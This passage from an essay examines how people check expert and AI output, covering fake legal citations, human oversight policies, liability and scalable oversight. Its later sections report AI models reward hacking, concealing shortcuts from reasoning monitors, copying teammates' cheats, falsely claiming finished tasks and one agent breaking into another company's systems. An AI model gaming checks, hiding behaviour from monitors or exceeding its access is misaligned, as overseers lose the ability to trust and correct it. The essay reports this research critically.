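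Science offers a rough comparison, because someone has searched for false references there without relying on complaints. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were to works that don't exist. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would probably find more fakes than judges have mentioned, and would be a far better measure of whether lawyers check their citations.

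### Why a cheap check still gets skipped

Penalties for fake citations are usually modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure for only 158 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers. These sums, which include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, had a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. The database records a professional sanction in 116 entries. Some courts have gone further. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's fake citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

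The checking model helps explain why some lawyers still risk not checking citations. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and each has a 2% chance of being invented. The chance that at least one is fake is then about one in three. If half of the briefs with fakes are exposed and the penalty is $3,000, a lawyer who checks nothing can expect to lose about $500. Looking up all 20 cases at five minutes each also costs $500 if his time is worth $300 an hour. Only the $3,000 comes from the data, and the other inputs are assumptions. If AI models improve until one citation in 500 is invented, his expected loss falls to about $60, well below the cost of checking.

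A real lawyer also risks his reputation, his clients and perhaps his licence, so he has more reason to check than these figures suggest. But he may not know that the tool invents things, or may trust it because a respected legal publisher sells it. In research published in 2025 and cited by UNC Law Library, leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Making references easier to check would probably achieve more than raising the penalties. Charlotin has built software that looks for hallucinated references automatically. A court could run it on every filing, which would make it matter much less whether the lawyer had felt responsible enough to check.

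A program of this kind can check that a case exists more easily than it can check what the case means. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute about legal fees in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. The cases were real, so someone had to read them, not just look up their names, to find the problem.

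The lawyer who did this chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa, the firm already had rules on using AI and had trained over 200 staff. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally but did not sanction the firm. That may be fair, since the firm had tried to prevent the mistake. It also means the firm avoided a sanction because of a policy and training that had not kept a false brief from reaching the court.

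Judges often care as much about how a lawyer responds once an error is found as about the error itself. The Fifth Circuit fined one lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Rewarding candour helps courts correct the record quickly. But leniency towards a lawyer who had no time to read a filing gives other local counsel less reason to insist on receiving theirs earlier.

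In most of these cases, an opponent or a judge caught what the signer missed, as the makers of lead additives caught the fault in the EPA's equation. Most other people who approve AI output have no opponent who will read it after them.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

A lawyer who doesn't look up his cases deserves much of the blame, but a benefits officer or nurse who approves the output of a system she can't inspect is harder to blame. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

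According to Green, the evidence suggests that people are generally bad at the job these policies give them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and when they override it they often make the decision worse. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly corrects it. That person takes the blame for failures, while the officials who bought the system and the company that built it escape scrutiny.

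He wants agencies to bear the burden instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A hospital could provide the evidence on oversight by running a trial like the heart-sound one on its own staff.

Green's evidence doesn't show that a weak reviewer is always worse than none. Participants in that trial raised accuracy from 0% to 58% in the final block but lowered it in the first, so a hospital would need to know how often its system fails before deciding whether to use reviewers. Green's proposal also needs someone competent to judge the agency's evidence, or it could produce the kind of paperwork Power described.

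In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the person who takes the blame for an accident to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology and the organization behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed largely on operator error. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close.

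In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators named her inattention as the main cause but also criticized Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

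Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description, because she could have looked at the road and braked. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs help, as the research on rare errors would predict, and Uber could have changed the task much more easily than she could. The subpostmasters fit the description better, since they had no way to find the faults the Post Office punished them for.

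### What else a person might be there for

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated decision without considering whether she can improve it. But they argue that catching errors is only one of nine roles people can play, several of which don't require judging whether the output is correct.

| Role | What it might look like | Does the person need to be able to judge the output? |
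|---|---|---|
| Corrective | A doctor overrides a missed heart murmur | Yes |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot fails | She needs to be able to do the task herself |
| Justificatory | An official gives an applicant the reasons for a refusal | Yes, if the reasons are to be the real ones |
| Dignitary | A person, not a screen, tells a patient she has cancer | No |
| Accountability | A court has someone it can hold liable | No |
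| Friction | A second signature slows down a drastic decision | No |

(The last column is an interpretation, not part of their article. Their other roles include protecting jobs and helping people use the system.)

Human approval can serve purposes other than accuracy, so the trials don't show that it is pointless. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to take responsibility for her treatment even if the doctor doesn't make it more accurate. If a benefits office pauses before stopping someone's payments, the claimant has time to object, whatever the official thinks of the algorithm.

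The other roles a human overseer can serve don't justify rules whose stated purpose is to prevent errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes human oversight as a way to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is mainly a corrective role. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to state which role they intend and then give the person what that role requires. They also warn that the roles can conflict. Someone who is there to slow a decision down may be under pressure to approve cases quickly. In medicine, someone whose main function is to be liable has a reason to protect herself even when that is worse for the patient.

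The pump company could apply their advice to its release form. If it wants customers to have someone to call when a shaft breaks, the manager can already do that. If it expects her to stop bad shafts from leaving the factory, it has to give her a test rig or an engineer.

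## What changes when the expert is an AI system

If the pump company hires an engineer to check the agent's analyses, it can hold him to account in ways it can't closely match with the agent. He spent years earning his licence and could lose it. He needs his salary, and other engineers will hear about it if his shafts break. He can foresee this before he signs off on an analysis, so he has a reason to take care.

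An AI system has no licence, income or professional reputation to protect. If its analysis is wrong, any penalty falls on the company that built the model or the company that used it.

| With a human engineer | With an AI system |
|---|---|
| A board can take away his licence | A regulator can withdraw a model version, but the developer and its customers bear the loss |
| Buyers remember his mistakes | Buyers can track a version's record, but the developer may soon replace that version |
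| He remembers being questioned about an error | The model starts its next task without that memory unless someone retrains it or adds a note |
| He can explain what he was thinking | The model can generate an explanation, which may leave out what led to the answer |
| A second engineer will often make different mistakes | A second copy will probably make the same ones |

Some of the differences favour the AI system. It can take far longer exams than any engineer. It also has no career to protect, which is one reason an engineer may hide a mistake, although training can still lead it to hide mistakes.

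Polished work has also become weaker evidence of effort. According to Stanford Law School's essay on accountability, a credible scientific paper used to take so much work that its publication was some evidence that somebody had done the research. Forty pages of tidy fatigue calculations once gave the manager similar evidence that somebody had done the analysis.

### What developer liability and insurance can reach

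Liability achieves most when it falls on someone who can prevent the error, and a developer can often do far more than the pump manager. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 shaft analyses a year for many companies and 5% are wrong. Half of the errors are traced to the developer, which pays $1 million for each. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% would save it $50 million a year, so it would gladly spend $10 million on test rigs. The same improvement is worth only $5,000 on a single analysis, so no small customer would pay for the rigs. (All the figures in this example and the next are invented.)

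An insurer could add to the pressure by charging less to cover models that do well on its own test cases. Test results are easier to observe than how careful an engineer was.

However, shared errors make AI systems harder to insure. If 1,000 engineers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a claim this year, their insurer can expect about ten claims and will very rarely see more than 20. If 1,000 companies use the same model, and it has a 1% chance of a flaw that affects them all, the average is still ten claims, but the insurer will face either none or 1,000. It may respond by capping its cover or excluding AI altogether.

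The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. This is almost the reverse of the presumption that hurt the subpostmasters. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover property used solely for business, so the pump company would have to rely on its contract with the developer.

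No one can be held liable for an error that nobody discovers, such as the wrongly rejected alloy. Liability only partly covers the errors that are discovered, because the pump company may have entered the wrong load or used a free model that a stranger had modified. Shavell's work also implies that a developer has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than everything it owns.

Even when liability works well, it gives the developer a reason to fix the model but no information about how to do so. The developer will often try more training, which can have unexpected effects.

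### When a penalty becomes part of training

Developers train many agents by letting them attempt tasks, scoring the results and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A monitoring program can subtract points when it detects a broken rule. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives this creates. If breaking a rule adds $b$ points, the monitor catches it with probability $m$ and the penalty is $F$, breaking the rule pays on average when

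$$b > m \cdot F.$$

The engineer who was tempted to skip a step also had to weigh the gain against the risk of a penalty. With a gain of 10 points, a penalty of 100 and a monitor that catches 20% of violations, the agent loses 10 points on average by breaking the rule. If the monitor catches only 5%, the agent gains 5 points on average.

Unlike an engineer, an AI agent in training may get thousands of chances to find out which shortcuts its auditors miss. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so $m$ can fall even as the developer raises $F$. Baum argues that more training can therefore make an agent less safe, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the underlying problem. This is an analysis of incentives, so we can't infer from it how often the problem occurs.

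Google came across a related effect by accident. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, or getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

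The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

This was one small run, and no released model came from it. In a similar run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. But the result doesn't show that the model was deliberately hiding anything, or what would happen if a developer penalized only the shortcuts. Reading the reasoning remained useful, because the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their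 reasoning, much as some judges go easier on lawyers who admit to a fake citation.

### Rejecting a cheat in front of other agents

A company can also judge an agent's work without retraining the agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what other agents do when they see the verdict. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

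Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone, and 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, where other agents could see how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents who then saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too.

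Agents were less likely to copy a cheat when the system rejected it than when the system accepted it, but an explanation could help more. In a team with one cheat and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after a second warning two did. Warnings were much less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

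These experiments don't show that sanctions fail, because the agents faced no penalty for a rejection and nobody retrained them. Vaid also used only programming problems and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. As an easy precaution, the pump company could still remove rejected analyses from the files its agents read, or attach the reason for each rejection.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

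The agents in those experiments broke a stated rule, and a reviewer could see the violation in the code. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry more about honest-looking work that contains errors nobody notices.

The paper considers a plan to have AI agents do *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The agents would help produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. This involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly. The paper sets aside deliberate sabotage by the agents and gives five reasons why reviewers could still miss errors more often than in human research.

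**Training selects for errors that look right.** Suppose that 10% of an agent's analyses are wrong, with two equally common kinds of error. Reviewers catch 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, which removes the same share of each kind. The error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but reviewers now catch only 18% of the remaining errors, compared with 50% before. A manager who still relies on the old catch rate will think that 2.5% of analyses contain an error that reviewers missed, when the true figure is about 4%.

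**An AI's mistakes may differ from a human's.** An AI agent designing a test for hidden goals might give the test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it.

AI agents with the same training may make the same mistake, and their studies may rest on the same assumption. Suppose ten studies of a new system all give favourable results. Each study was certain to give that result if the system is safe, and had a 50% chance of giving it if the system is unsafe. If the studies are independent, together they multiply the odds that the system is safe by 1,024. But if there is a 10% chance that they share a false assumption that would make all ten results favourable even for an unsafe system, they multiply the odds by only about 10, and a thousand more studies of the same kind would hardly raise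 that figure.

**Reviewers have more to check.** Naito's problem of too many items and too little reviewer time applies here too, and a larger body of evidence makes shared assumptions harder to find.

**Some arguments may be too hard for people to follow.** An AI system might use concepts that no human expert has, or patterns it found in more data than anyone could read. A more qualified reviewer would not help if no person could follow the argument.

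The paper makes an argument and doesn't measure how often such errors survive review. Human researchers also write to convince reviewers and share assumptions with each other, so AI systems differ from them in degree. There is some evidence that the pressure matters, though. According to developers' own 2026 reports, cited in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks designed to be impossible, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks in 29% of attempts.

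### When it isn't safe to wait and see

Reviewers have always missed errors, but in most fields the errors come to light later. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Accountability also depends on errors coming to light. The inquiry into the Hyatt walkways began because they fell, and a licensing board was still able to question the engineers afterwards.

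Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers have no safe way to test directly whether a powerful AI system would cause a disaster if it had the chance, because they would have to give it the chance. They therefore test something related, such as whether a model is honest in an artificial situation, and must then judge how well the results predict its behavior in real use. If they are too optimistic, the company will release the system before anyone finds the mistake.

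In the checking model, $r$ is the chance that somebody traces an error to the signer. If the error leads to an irreversible catastrophe, $r$ may be close to zero because nobody is left to impose a penalty, and raising the penalty would then have almost no effect. The developer's staff still have a strong reason to be careful, since they would suffer too, but accountability adds little to that reason.

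Smaller failures do come to light, as when the OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and developers can learn from them. The paper also accepts that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. But methods that work on these models may not work on much more capable ones. Evidence about the worst failures therefore has to come from checks that people can make before release.

### Machine-checked proof

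Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, no matter who or what wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Roughly, the result means that a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to the company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it.

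Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, hadn't yet understood the proof when he wrote about it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he believed it anyway because Lean had certified it and human experts had checked and understood it. Some of those experts explain the argument in Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. Aaronson was in a similar position to the pump manager, except that a program and other people had run good tests for him.

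Lean can't tell whether the statement it checked is the one people meant. The conjecture concerns a polynomial $p$ of degree $d$ in many on-off variables, with values between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a variable measures how much $p$ typically changes when that variable flips. The theorem says that some variable has

$$\text{influence} \ge \left(\frac{\text{variance of } p}{d}\right)^{C}$$

for a fixed number $C$, however many variables there are. If someone had typed a bound that shrinks as the number of variables grows, the statement could have been easy to prove, and Lean would have accepted that proof too. It would not have settled the conjecture.

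Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed a test of whether they matched the original. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the translations that Lean accepted but that failed this test had real errors.

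Experts make these mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main results of 50 research papers by hand and reviewed the translations carefully. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which an AI system translates the Lean code back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original. It first removes comments from the code, since they might describe what the author intended instead of what the code means.

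Lean may also contain bugs, and some past bugs made it possible to prove that 0 = 1. In November an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that an AI system could exploit such bugs but sees no sign that this happened here. By then, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that had a Lean certificate, while several AI results without a certificate had failed.

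For the pump company, Lean could confirm that the predicted lifetime follows from the stated load, the properties of the steel and a formula for fatigue, but not that the load is right or that the formula is accurate for real steel. The check would still help the manager, because she can't follow the mathematics but knows enough about pumps to question the load.

### Old results and expert samples

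The company can check whether the formula describes real steel by using shafts that have already been in service for years. It could give the agent their drawings, withhold what happened to them and compare the agent's predictions with the results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test for research agents, using completed projects too recent to be in the model's training data. Such tests avoid the wait for outcomes, provided that new work resembles the old, but they can't cover a design that nobody has built.

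The company could also ask an expert to examine a random sample. The earlier audit calculations showed that this deters carelessness, and it can also measure how far to trust an automatic checker. Zhang and colleagues used two AI models to judge whether translations were accurate, then compared the AI verdicts with those of three human reviewers on 59 outputs. The AI verdict matched the human majority in 54 cases, wrongly accepted two translations and wrongly rejected three.

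An overseer who knows these error rates can use the checker on thousands of other items, but the measurements go out of date when the models being checked improve and the checker doesn't. When the researchers tried two newer models, one of the AI judges rejected 54 of their translations, but a review by stronger models found real translation errors in only four. A sample also shows how common errors are but not where the rest of them are, and it requires an expert who can recognize them.

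### Using AI systems to help people check

*Scalable oversight* is meant to extend what people can judge. One method breaks a hard question into easier ones. The fatigue analysis might be split into questions about the load, the steel, the stress calculation and the number of times the pump starts each day, and the manager could answer the last one herself. In another method, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and point out flaws in each other's arguments, so a person has to judge only the point on which the systems disagree.

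Debate has worked well in some tests. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate between two AI models. The software marked whether each quotation really came from the story, so the judges had some facts to rely on. A debate about an untested alloy might not give judges any such facts.

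*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a weaker AI system would successfully oversee a stronger one, based on how models of different ability performed in four games. With a gap in ability that would give the better chess player about 91% of the points, it estimates that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other games, which included finding malicious code. The games are simplified, and the estimates assume that the stronger system is trying to win.

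The results from 2026 are more encouraging where the AI system isn't working against the checker. AI audits helped Browning and colleagues find mistakes that careful experts had missed, and Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. But both checks had a fairly clear standard, either a published theorem or an explicit rule.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current methods can handle a full safety assessment. Splitting the assessment into smaller questions helps only if those questions are easier than the original. Some will still require judgments on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Someone must then combine the answers, and existing methods don't properly account for answers that are wrong for the same reason.

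### Can checking keep pace?

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would begin with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI agents could do much of this research, including on better oversight and on tools for looking inside AI systems, and people could use the results to help check the rest of the research. The first agents would only need to match the best human researchers, so nobody would have to start by checking the work of a superintelligence. Companies that want to automate science and engineering will run into many of the same problems, so they will have a commercial reason to solve them.

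Some recent evidence supports Carlsmith. The newer models that Zhang and colleagues tested made few translation errors. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But researchers could measure these improvements only because they had some way to recognize errors and cheating. Carlsmith still thinks failure is plausible, partly because AI capabilities may advance too fast for the checking methods to be ready in time.

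If a few decisive experiments can show whether a system is safe, people may be able to check each one thoroughly with help from AI. But if a safety assessment depends on hundreds of studies with overlapping assumptions, someone will have to judge how they fit together, and no proof checker or test rig can yet do that.
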